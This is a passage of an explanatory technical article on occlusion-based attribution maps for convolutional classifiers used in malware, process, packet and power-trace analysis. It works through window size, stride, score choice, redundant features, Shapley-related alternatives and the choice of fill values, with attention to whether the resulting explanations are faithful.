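# Occlusion-based attribution for convolutional security classifiers, and whether its explanations are faithful

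## Security classifiers that read grids, and what an explanation of them claims

Occlusion-based attribution explains a trained classifier's output by overwriting one part of an input, running the classifier again and recording how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part produces an attribution map, which scores each part by how much it contributed to the output. In computer security, researchers apply the method to convolutional neural networks that classify program files, the processes running on a machine, network packets, and the power consumption of encryption chips. The map can misrepresent the classifier's behavior, and an analyst can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate map.

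### From cells to a score

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes a grid of numbers and returns one score for each class. Its basic component is the filter, a small block of weights, set by training, that slides across the grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the cells beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1 gives 0 over three equal cells and 200 over cells holding 200, 120 and 0, so it responds to values that fall from left to right. The results for all positions form that filter's activation map. Later layers run new filters over the activation maps of earlier ones, which lets them respond to larger patterns.

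Using the same weights at every position greatly reduces the number of parameters in a layer. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* calculate that the first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest would need about 106 million parameters with separate weights at every position, but needs 34,944 with shared weights. Sharing weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The notes mention centred photographs of faces as a case where this may not hold, because eyes and hair always appear in their own regions.

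Pooling then shrinks each activation map. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average pooling keeps the mean. *Pooling*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example of max-pooling in which a 2 by 2 window slides over a 3 by 3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order. The four maxima are 4, 5, 7 and 8. The cells holding 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 are never the largest in a window, so a small change to any of them leaves the output the same, but setting the 3 to 100 makes it the maximum in two windows. Setting the 8 to zero lowers the last output only to 7, the next-largest value in that window. Both effects recur whenever someone tries to measure a cell's importance by altering it.

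The last layer combines the remaining values into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In an example from *Softmax Regression* in Dive into Deep Learning, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. With two classes, say malicious and benign, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. If *d* is the malicious logit minus the benign logit, the probability of the malicious class is $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

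That curve flattens at both ends, so equal drops in *d* can change the probability of malware by very different amounts. If removing some bytes lowers *d* from 6 to 3, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, and a map drawn from probabilities shows almost nothing. If *d* falls from 1.5 to −1.5, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.18.

### Four kinds of grid

CNNs suit data with a known grid-like layout, such as time series in one dimension and images in two, according to *Convolutional Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*. But any table of numbers can be treated as a grid, even if its neighbouring cells are unrelated. In a thought experiment from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, one applies the same shuffle to the pixels of every image and retrains the network. A network that treats the image as a plain list of numbers reaches the same accuracy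 as before, but a CNN loses the local patterns that its filters depend on. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, therefore initially expects the CNN to do poorly. For each security input, one can likewise ask which local patterns, if any, a shuffle would destroy.

A byte image is a program file drawn as a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte and the byte's value, from 0 to 255, as the brightness. The standard construction fills the top row from left to right and then moves to the next. *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) calls this line by line. Files from one malware family often produce very similar textures, which is why image classifiers are appealing. Horizontal neighbours are consecutive bytes and belong together, since an instruction or a text string usually spans several bytes. Vertical neighbours depend on the chosen width.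 In an image 256 pixels wide, byte 1000 sits above byte 1256, but another width would put a different byte below it. Brightness is also a poor guide to meaning. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, 116 can stand for "jump if equal" and 117 for "jump if not equal", yet the two pixels are almost the same grey.

Other classifiers read the file directly as a sequence of bytes instead of converting it to an image. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes one such network, MalConv, which reads up to 2 MB of a Windows program. It translates each byte value into a vector of eight learned numbers, so neighboring values such as 116 and 117 can have very different vectors. Each of its 128 filters covers 500 bytes and moves in steps of 500, so the windows never overlap. Max-pooling then keeps only the strongest response of each filter across the whole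 file. A file of the maximum size has 4,195 windows, and at most 128 of them, about 3%, contribute to the classification. Pooling therefore discards most of a large file, like the losing cells in the pooling example.

Bytes in a program also depend on one another across long distances. A Windows executable starts with a header that holds metadata and pointers to the sections, which contain the code and data. Suciu and colleagues point out that changing bytes arbitrarily can break the program or stop it from loading. A classifier that never runs the file will still score the broken version.

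Neighbouring cells mean much less in a process matrix, which is a table of one machine's activity at one moment, with a row for each process and a column for each metric, such as processor time, memory or disk writes. Classifiers that read these matrices do what Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, call online detection, which monitors a whole running system instead of judging one file. Their survey lists several studies that apply CNNs to the processes of virtual machines in the cloud.

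Each cell holds one metric for one process. The rows follow the order in which the monitoring tool lists the processes, unless the designers sort them, and the columns follow an order someone chose. Shuffling the rows or columns loses no information about the machine, although a CNN trained on one order may well fail on another. A filter that covers two rows responds to the pairing of, say, a web server with whatever process is listed below it. The assumption behind shared weights, that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in the grid, fails here much as it does for centred faces, because a drop in value from left to right means one thing between processor time and memory and another between disk reads and disk writes.

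In a packet grid, only some adjacent cells are meaningfully related. A common layout gives each packet a row and each byte or header field a column. The four bytes of an IPv4 address belong together, but cells on either side of a field boundary are adjacent only because the protocol's designers put the fields in that order. The order of successive packets carries information if they come from the same connection, but adjacent packets may be unrelated if the grid mixes connections. Some designs instead fold the bytes of one packet into a square, which makes vertical neighbours arbitrary, as in a byte image.

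A power trace is the easiest of the four to justify as CNN input. It is a series of measurements of the power a chip draws during encryption. Each cell is one measurement and its neighbours are the measurements just before and after it, so shuffling the cells would destroy the order in the data. The task differs from malware detection because the classifier tries to infer a value that depends on the secret key. If it succeeds, the chip leaks information about the key, and a good explanation identifies when the leak occurs.

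These differences also affect any map drawn over the grid. A square patch is a natural piece of a photograph, but in a process matrix it cuts across several unrelated processes, so a whole row is a far more sensible unit to score.

### Ways of assigning the scores

There are many alternatives to occlusion. Those below are all post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it is trained. Manthena and colleagues divide such methods into model-agnostic ones, which work on any model, and model-specific ones, which need a certain type of model. In practice, the two groups differ in how much access they need to the model's internals.

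| Method | How it scores a part of the input | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Overwrites the part and takes the change in the output | Outputs only |
| Gradient saliency | Takes the rate at which the class score changes when the cell changes by a tiny amount | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, often all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies by the difference between the two | Gradients and a reference input |
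| CAM (class activation map) | Adds up the last activation maps, using the weights that link each one to the class score | A network that averages each of those maps just before its final layer |
| Grad-CAM | Forms the same kind of sum, but weights each activation map by its average gradient | A convolutional layer and gradients |
| HiResCAM | Multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the maps, with no averaging | A convolutional layer and gradients |
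| ScoreCAM | Uses each activation map as a mask on the input and weights it by the class score that results | A convolutional layer and outputs |
| LIME | Switches parts on and off in many random combinations, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and reports its coefficients | Outputs only |
| SHAP | Estimates a share from game theory, the Shapley value: the average change in the output when the part joins the others, over every order of joining | Outputs only, in its general form |

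Two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier pooling window, which holds 4, 5, 7 and 8, three methods give different values for how much the cell with the 8 contributes to the maximum. Integrated gradients, starting from all zeros, gives it 8, because that cell is the largest at every point on the path. Occlusion with zero gives it 1, because the output drops only to 7. An exact Shapley calculation, with zero for absent cells, gives it 3.33. Each number is correct under a slightly different definition of contribution, and an analyst who sees only the coloured picture cannot tell which definition was used.

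### What the model used, what is malicious, what convinces

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map over the input as a claim about which parts mattered more to the model's decision. They write about language processing, but the point also holds for bytes and processes. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. In security, readers can also confuse these with what makes the sample malicious, which is a fact about the program and doesn't depend on the model or the analyst.

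A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine to restore it in memory at launch. Software firms use packers to shrink or protect their products, and malware authors use them to hide code. If most of the packed files in a hypothetical malware detector's training data are malicious, the detector can reach high accuracy by responding to the restoring routine. When this detector is given a packed program that steals passwords, it uses the packer's routine, but the file is malicious because of its payload, the code that steals the passwords, which is still scrambled at this stage. An analyst might find a different feature convincing, such as a readable web address with an odd spelling.

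A map that highlights the packer's routine is faithful, even if an analyst mistakes the highlighted bytes for the malicious code. A map that highlights the web address is unfaithful, because erasing the address would not change the model's score. Yet a panel of analysts would probably rate the web-address map higher.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-made labels, because such labels reflect what the model *should* do. In the packer case, scoring against an expert's list of the malicious functions in the file would penalise the faithful map for accurately showing what a bad detector relies on.

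Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking maps would accompany the correct answers, but the maps would contain no information about how the model works.

The remaining evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, noting that researchers can assess it only through proxies, that these proxies rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Heat-maps pose a further difficulty because tests of them commonly assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg record this assumption without endorsing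 it, and max-pooling plainly violates it. They prefer grading faithfulness to passing or failing a method, since a method may be faithful enough for one model or region of inputs but not for another. That seems right for security classifiers, because a good result on power traces, where neighbouring cells belong together, is weak evidence about process matrices.

### What analysts want from a map

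People most often want these explanations to help with triage, the quick sorting of alerts into those that deserve attention and those that can wait. An alert based on a strange part of the input may be a false alarm. For byte images, Brosolo and colleagues suggest combining the maps of many samples into one cumulative map for each malware family, so that an analyst can check whether a new sample's highlighted regions match those of its supposed family. They also warn that reading such maps is subjective and takes expertise. Unlike a highlighted dog in a photograph, a bright band in a malware image can't be interpreted until someone works out which bytes it covers.

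Analysts also want to know where to start disassembling a large file, or which process to stop on a compromised machine, since an online detector's verdict covers the machine as a whole. A faithful explanation can locate the malicious part only if the model relied on that part, and no explanation method can guarantee that it did.

Engineers who look for faults in a detector need only to know what its output depends on, even if that turns out to be a poor reason to flag a file. In the packer case, the faithful map doesn't help the analyst find the password stealer, but the engineer can use it to find out why the detector keeps flagging harmless installers.

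## How occlusion turns score changes into a map

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and, for each position of the square, plotted the probability of the correct class and the most probable label in separate maps. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball".

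They also examined the network's internal activations, which did not always agree with the occlusion results. For a photograph of a car, the strongest activation map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the score for the correct class the most.

These early maps plot the probability itself, so low values mark the important regions. Later software added the subtraction and averaging that are now standard.

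### From one window to a whole map

Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, implements the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact input and record its score.
2. Choose a window, such as 16 by 16 cells, and a stride, which is the number of cells the window moves each time.
3. Place the window in one corner and overwrite the cells under it with the fill.
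4. Run the classifier again and subtract the new score from the original one.
5. Move the window by one stride and repeat until it has covered the whole grid.
6. Give each cell the average of the differences from all the windows that covered it.

For a set of cells *S* under one window, the difference is

$$A(S) = f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow r})$$

where *f* is the score, *x* the input and $x_{S \leftarrow r}$ the same input with *S* replaced by the fill *r*. Captum uses zeros unless the user supplies something else, and the choice can change the map a great deal. A positive difference means that the part supported the class, and a negative one that it counted against it.

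Averaging the drops from all the windows that cover a cell spreads credit to cells that don't affect the score. Suppose a model's score depends only on the third of five cells in a row, and falls by 6 points when the fill replaces that cell. With a window of two cells and a stride of one, the four windows produce drops of 0, 6, 6 and 0. After averaging, the five cells score 0, 3, 6, 3 and 0, so the third cell's neighbours get half its credit because they share a window with it. With a stride of two, the windows no longer overlap, and the third and fourth cells both score 6, so the map no longer shows which of them matters.

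### Window, stride and cost

The number of window positions along each side of the grid is (side − window) / stride, rounded up, plus one. A 256 by 256 byte image with a window of 16 and a stride of 8 has 240/8 + 1 = 31 positions each way. The map needs 31 × 31 = 961 classifier runs, plus one for the intact image. With Captum's default stride of 1, the same window would need 241 × 241 = 58,081 runs, plus one.

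Those 961 differences produce a map of 32 by 32 blocks, each 8 by 8 pixels. All 64 pixels in a block lie under the same windows, so they get the same average. That average covers four differences for an interior block, two for a block along an edge, and one for a corner block.

Defaults vary between libraries, so papers that just say "occlusion" may mean quite different computations. The explanation toolkit for MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, sets both window and stride to 1/32 of the side, which splits a 256 by 256 image into 1,024 separate windows of 8 by 8. It also divides each cell's total by one more than the number of windows covering that cell. When windows don't overlap, this halves every score. But on grids of 32 cells or fewer per side, the toolkit switches to overlapping 3 by 3 windows. A corner cell then scores half of its average measured change and an interior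 cell nine-tenths, so a small process matrix would have artificially faint corners.

Stride can also make coverage uneven. xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow* defaults to a 50 by 50 window with a stride of 20, which covers some pixels more often than others because 20 doesn't divide 50. A stride larger than the window leaves gaps between windows, and Captum doesn't allow one.

Window size limits which patterns the map can reveal. If the window is smaller than the pattern the model responds to, enough of the pattern may remain for the score to stay about the same. In the earlier max-pooling example, a window that covers only the 8 lowers the maximum to 7. A larger window removes the whole pattern but also whatever lies beside it, so the map can't show which of the two affected the score.

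The shape of the window also matters for security data. In a byte image 256 pixels wide, a 16 by 16 window overwrites 16 separate pieces of 16 bytes each, spread over 3,856 bytes of the file. A window one row high and 256 columns wide overwrites the same number of bytes in one continuous piece. In a process matrix, a window one row high and as wide as the table removes one process, so a machine with 100 processes needs 100 runs of the classifier.

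Someone who doesn't know the right window size can try several. On the 256 by 256 image, square windows of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, each moving by half its width, take 3,969, 961 and 225 runs. That is 5,155 runs in total, most of them for the smallest window.

### Which score to subtract

MindSpore's toolkit subtracts probabilities, and so does the occlusion function in MONAI, a medical-imaging library. Captum subtracts the outputs of the user's function, which may be logits or probabilities.

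Because the softmax curve is flat at its ends, the probability map of a confident verdict can look empty. For example, a fall in the logit difference from 6 to 4 lowers the probability of malware only from 0.998 to 0.982. Comparing the brightness of such maps across samples therefore makes little sense. An empty probability map correctly shows that occluding any one window would not have changed the verdict, but it gives an engineer little idea of what the verdict depends on.

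Within one sample, the probability always falls when the logit difference does, so the windows rank in the same order on both scales, but the relative sizes of their drops change. Starting from a logit difference of 6, drops of 1, 2 and 6 become probability drops of 0.004, 0.016 and 0.498. The largest drop is six times the smallest in logit difference, but more than 100 times the smallest in probability.

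When windows overlap and each cell's drops are averaged, switching from logits to probabilities can even change the order of the cells. Suppose two windows cover cell P, with logit drops of 0 and 6, and two others cover cell Q, with logit drops of 4 each. Q ranks higher on logits, with an average drop of 4 against P's 3, but P ranks higher on probabilities, with 0.25 against Q's 0.12.

If the score is the drop in the malicious logit alone, a part can score above zero without affecting the verdict. For example, if overwriting a part lowers both the malicious and the benign logit by 2, the part gets a score of 2 even though the verdict is unchanged. The difference between the two logits, also called the log-odds, avoids this problem and doesn't flatten out as the probability does, so it seems the best default for a two-class detector. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020)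 mentions log-odds as one of the outputs a removal method can explain.

### Redundant parts, and parts that need each other

Occlusion removes one part at a time, so it can go wrong when the effect of one part depends on another. For example, an input might have two parts, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when overwritten. Three small models all score the full input 1 and the empty input 0.

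| | Either part suffices | Both parts needed | Each part adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | max(*a*, *b*) | *a* × *b* | (*a* + *b*) / 2 |
| Drop when *a* goes | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Drop when *b* goes | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Drop when both go | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two parts of an input, *a* and *b*, are redundant if either is enough to maintain the score. Overwriting either one alone changes nothing, so the occlusion map is blank even though the score depends entirely on these two parts. Malware that runs as two identical processes could produce such a map if either process is enough for detection. Covert and colleagues note that removing features one by one can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a great deal together.

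If a detector needs both parts to produce its score, overwriting either one removes the whole score, so each part is credited with all of it. For example, a detector might react only to a program that both opens another process and writes to that process's memory. If the original score is 1, the two occlusion scores add up to 2.

The zeros in the redundant case are correct measurements, because the score doesn't change when only *a* is occluded. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from them that the model ignores *a*.

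The Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts can join, gives each part one half in all three models. Two parts can join in only two orders, and each part comes first in one of them. If either part suffices, the first to join raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each part therefore averages one half in both cases.

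That divides the credit more fairly, but it doesn't show how the model combines the parts. An analyst who sees one half for each part can't tell whether stopping one of two suspicious processes would clear the alert, but can tell from the drops in the table. Subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop gives +1 when the parts are redundant, −1 when both are required and 0 when their effects add up.

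### Where occlusion sits among related methods

The general formula for the Shapley value shows what occlusion leaves out. Let *D* be the set of all *d* parts, and let *v*(*T*) be the score when only the parts in *T* remain and the fill replaces the rest. The value of part *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change from adding part *i* to a set *T* of other parts, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in *T* come before *i* in a random order. Occlusion computes only the bracket in which *T* contains every other part. That bracket has a weight of 1/*d* in the Shapley value, or 1/256 when there are 256 parts.

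Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of parts that are present. Whether this estimate is unbiased depends on whether the model combines the parts by simple addition. The paper says it is enough for the features inside the patch to be independent of those outside, but its own running example contradicts this. The model in that example multiplies two features, and occlusion gives each feature 1 while the Shapley value gives each one half, even when the features are independent in the data.

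Their taxonomy covers additive methods, whose scores are generally meant to sum to the difference between the real prediction and the prediction for a reference input. It describes each method by up to five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the real input
- the distribution of perturbed inputs
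- the conservation rule, which fixes what a method passes back through the network's layers

Occlusion is a perturbation method and has no path or conservation rule. Its scores total 0 and 2 in the toy models, so they don't satisfy the summing property, known as completeness.

Covert and colleagues describe 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to explain, and how to summarise the effects. Occlusion replaces features with zeros, explains the prediction, and summarises the effect of removing each part individually. Its closest relatives each differ in one choice. PredDiff replaces the zeros with values that are likely given the rest of the input. CXPlain explains the model's error instead of its prediction. RISE changes the summary, averaging over many random removals.

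The scheme helps trace why two maps disagree. For a redundant part, occlusion can give 0 and the Shapley value one half even when the model, output and fill are the same and only the summary differs. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share underlying choices.

### Removing parts together

The obvious way to handle redundancy is to overwrite several parts at once. Testing every pair of 100 processes takes 4,950 runs, which is feasible. Testing every pair of the 961 windows in the byte image takes 461,280 runs, and testing every triple takes about 147 million.

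A much quicker check overwrites all the parts that scored near zero at once, which takes only one extra run. If the score stays about the same, the model can reach this verdict without them. If it falls, either some of those parts can substitute for one another or the input was altered so heavily that the model's output is unreliable, and it is worth testing smaller groups.

A greedy search builds a set of parts one at a time, re-testing all the remaining candidates after each choice. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of parts, and 64 regions need 2,080 tests. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a blank image and restore regions, and they point out that one-step scores can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. For example, in the toy model that needs both parts, restoring either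 part alone scores 0, so the scores can't guide the first choice. A search that removes parts from the full input has the same problem with redundant parts, because removing either one alone doesn't change the score.

Gu and colleagues propose two ways to give the search a better starting point. CoPAIR groups neighbouring regions, tests the groups singly and then in pairs, and passes the best candidate to the fine search. Its weakness is that a group can mix parts of the object with background and redundant regions. TRACE instead samples masks that keep a fixed number of regions, then makes the regions kept by the best-scoring masks more likely to be kept in the next round. The computation it needs depends on the number of rounds and samples, not on the number of regions. It returns the best mask it tried, but a better one may exist. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on photographs,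 where neighbouring regions belong together far more reliably than neighbouring rows of a process matrix do.

RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gives up on testing chosen combinations and uses random ones. It draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeps or blanks each cell with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by this mask and runs the classifier. After *N* masks, the importance of pixel *λ* is

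$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda)$$

Here $M_k(\lambda)$ is how much of the pixel the *k*-th mask lets through, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average of that amount. The formula estimates the average score over masks that keep the pixel.

In the toy model where either part suffices, every mask that keeps *a* or *b* scores 1, so RISE finds both parts that occlusion missed. But a third, irrelevant part *c* would get 0.75, because three-quarters of the masks that keep it also keep *a* or *b*. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, is the average score over masks that keep a part minus the average over masks that remove it. It is one half for *a* and *b* and zero for *c*, and one can estimate it from the same kind of random masks.

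Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks for one image network and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. The sliding-window method they compared it with needed only 441 runs, using a 64 by 64 window and a stride of 8 on 224 by 224 images. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding window 0.142 on the deletion test, where lower is better. Some of that gain may come from masking smaller regions, since one cell of the RISE grid covers a quarter of the sliding window's area. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE requires heavy computation and that some of its maps are noisy. The amount of computation hasn't fallen much in practice, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses 4,000 masks per image.

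RISE also suits photographs better than files because its smooth masks dim pixels at the edges of a blanked area instead of removing them. Halving a pixel's brightness only darkens that part of the scene, but halving the byte 116 in a program gives 58, which is a different instruction.

Shapley sampling requires the most computation of these remedies. It starts from a fully overwritten input, restores the parts one at a time in random order, and assigns each part the change in score that follows. For a byte image split into 256 blocks of 16 by 16, one order takes about 256 runs and 100 orders take about 25,600. When two parts are redundant, a single order assigns all the credit to one of them. After 100 orders, the estimated share for each is typically within about 0.05 of one half, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. The exact calculation requires a run for every subset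 of parts, or over a million runs for 20 parts. KernelSHAP, a common alternative, fits a weighted linear model to the scores of a sample of subsets.

Occlusion needs less computation than averaging methods such as RISE and Shapley sampling, and its scores depend less on the values that replace the removed blocks, because it removes less of the input. When a file is divided into 256 blocks, each altered input keeps 255 of them. RISE and Shapley sampling remove about half of the blocks on average, and few classifiers have been trained on files that are half zeros.

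## What to put in place of the removed input

Every occlusion score compares the real input with a chosen alternative, so it depends on both the removed part and what replaces it. Sarpong and Commey note that every additive attribution method needs such a reference point, even if nobody states it.

A linear model shows the effect exactly. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the cells, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Writing the fill $r_i$ into cell *i* changes only one term, so the cell's occlusion score is

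$$A_i = w_i x_i - w_i r_i = w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

With a weight of 0.02 and a byte value of 100, the cell scores 2 if the fill is 0, −0.56 if it is 128, and 0 if it is 100. Changing only the fill, with the same model and file, makes the cell appear to support the class, count against it or have no effect.

With any classifier, linear or not, a region that already equals the fill gets an occlusion score of zero, because overwriting it doesn't change the input. A zero score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a region. A nonzero score is much better evidence that the model uses it, because a region the model ignores scores zero under every fill.

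Executables contain many zeros. The linker, the tool that assembles a program file, typically pads each section with zeros to a multiple of 512 bytes, and some malware authors add long runs of zeros to push a file over a scanner's size limit. In a byte image, long runs of padding appear as black bands. If most files of one family end in such a band, a classifier can learn to use the band as a shortcut for recognising the family. Occluding the band with zeros leaves the input unchanged, so the band scores exactly zero however heavily the classifier relies on it. An engineer looking for shortcuts would have to repeat the run with another fill to find this one.

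A paper that reports only "zero fill" leaves unclear what replaced the removed input, because the effect of a zero depends on the stage at which it is written. Many image classifiers subtract the dataset mean from each pixel before the first layer, so a zero is black if written before that step and average grey if written after it. In MalConv, setting a byte to 0 generally differs from setting its vector to zeros, because the model learns a vector for byte 0 that is usually not all zeros.

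### Common fills and how they fail

The usual replacements for photographs are black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) gives these three as its examples of a blank reference image. There are a few more options for security data.

| Fill | What the score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The change from the real part to black pixels or padding | Real padding scores zero, and the black patch may itself resemble one of the classes |
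| Dataset mean | The change from the real part to an average value | An average of byte values has no meaning in a program |
| Random noise | The change from the real part to values without a pattern | In a file, noise resembles compressed or encrypted data |
| Blur | The loss of fine detail | Coarse shapes survive, so the model may still recognise the part |
| Benign content | The difference between this part and a part of a harmless sample | The donor sample brings its own evidence |
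| Values from a conditional model | What the part adds to what the rest of the input already suggests | Predictable parts score near zero, and the model may write the evidence back |

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, compared five fills on a CNN that marks flooded areas in radar images: the image's minimum value, the mean of one class, a constant drawn from the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels in shuffled order. The resulting maps were ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. Water looks dark on radar, so filling a region with the minimum value added water to the scene, although a person might see a neutral black square. Gaussian noise caused a similar problem when they tested the maps, because the network labelled noisy regions as water regardless of their original content.

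The same could happen with a malware detector that has learned to associate random-looking bytes with packed files. Replacing harmless code with noise would raise the malware score, so the map would show that code as evidence against malware.

A quick check is to classify an input made only of the fill. Picard, Boissin and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) and found that most of the usual fills produced confident predictions. If a file of only zeros gets a strongly benign score, replacing any part of a file with zeros may push the verdict towards benign.

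In the linear model, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a cell, instead of replacing its value, changes the score by $w_i/2$ on average. This average change depends on the cell's weight but not on its value. Picard and colleagues use this model to show that the choice of fill can determine which explanation method does best on a deletion test. With zeros, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input give the best rankings. With added noise, the best rankings come from gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

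### Values predicted from the surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried to avoid choosing a single fill. Their method, prediction difference analysis, averages the prediction over everything that might plausibly have been in the removed region *S*:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus S}) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x_{\setminus S})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus S}, s)$$

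Here *c* is the class, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the rest of the input, and *s* is one possible content of the region. The region's score is the log-odds of the class on the intact input minus the log-odds of this average.

Zintgraf and colleagues sampled replacement content because no one can list every possibility. For each 10-by-10-pixel window, they drew ten fills from a normal distribution conditional on the bordering pixels in the surrounding 14-by-14 patch. A simpler version takes patches from the same position in other images and ignores the surroundings. They judged by eye that the conditional version's maps concentrated more on the object, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

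If the score is linear, averaging over the samples gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{rest}])$, where the expectation is the cell's value as predicted from the other cells. A cell now scores highly only if the model uses it and its neighbours do not predict it well. Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an advantage because predictable pixels are redundant, but it can be a drawback for an engineer checking a detector. A good predictor fills a gap in a run of zeros with more zeros, so padding scores about zero even if the model uses it, just as it does with a zero fill.

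Better generators are more likely to fill the gap with evidence for the class being explained. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model fills the removed background with more snow, and it may also put snow where the dog was removed, which adds evidence for "husky". Similarly, a generator trained on packed programs could write a packer's restoring routine back into the gap, so removing the routine would hardly change the output of a detector that relies on it.

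The sampling also assumes that a pixel's relation to its neighbours is the same everywhere in the image. That is reasonable for photographs but not for executables, where the header, code and text follow different rules. A conditional model for files would need to account for the kind of region it was filling.

It is also slow. On the hardware of the time, Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Ten samples for each of the 961 windows in the earlier byte image would take 9,610 classifier runs.

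### Bytes in context and evidence from the donor

The meaning of a byte depends on its place in the file. In a text string, a zero byte usually marks the end. In the header field that counts a program's sections, zeros mean that there are none. Between sections, zeros are padding, and in 32-bit machine code two consecutive zero bytes form an instruction that adds one number to another. Overwriting bytes with zeros therefore makes a different change in each region, so the resulting drops in the classifier's score aren't strictly comparable.

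Replacing the removed bytes with the dataset's mean byte value is even odder. If the mean were 101, the replacement would be the ASCII letter "e" repeated.

Overwriting can break a program, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the map. An engineer who only wants to know what the detector's output depends on can still use its response to a broken file. But an analyst may want to know whether the detector would catch a version of the malware without a certain function, which requires a file that runs, and blind overwriting seldom produces one. Process matrices are easier to alter plausibly because one can replace a whole row with the record of a real process.

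Benign content helps analysts check whether the detector would still raise an alert if a region looked normal, a question they often have. But the result also depends on which benign file supplies the replacement. Suppose the original region adds 0.5 to the difference between the malicious and benign logits, and a region from a well-known text editor adds −3. The swap lowers the difference by 3.5, mostly because the new bytes look so harmless. A map that highlights the region is accurate, but an analyst who searches there for malicious code may find very little.

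Using several donor files and reporting the spread would show how much the attributions depend on the choice of donor. Inserting regions from other malicious files would be a useful control. If these lower the score as much as benign regions do, the drop probably comes from disrupting the file rather than from the benign content.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a similar fill in medical imaging, replacing pixels with the average value at the same position across all healthy training samples. It also tests two simpler fills, the image mean and the midpoint between the image's smallest and largest values. The results of the removal tests depended on the fill, and nothing indicated which fill was right, so the paper stops treating such tests as a meaningful measure of attribution quality in its setting. An average benign program would be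 an even worse fill, because byte 5,000 may be code in one program and text in another, whereas organs appear in roughly the same place in every scan.

### Inputs unlike the training data

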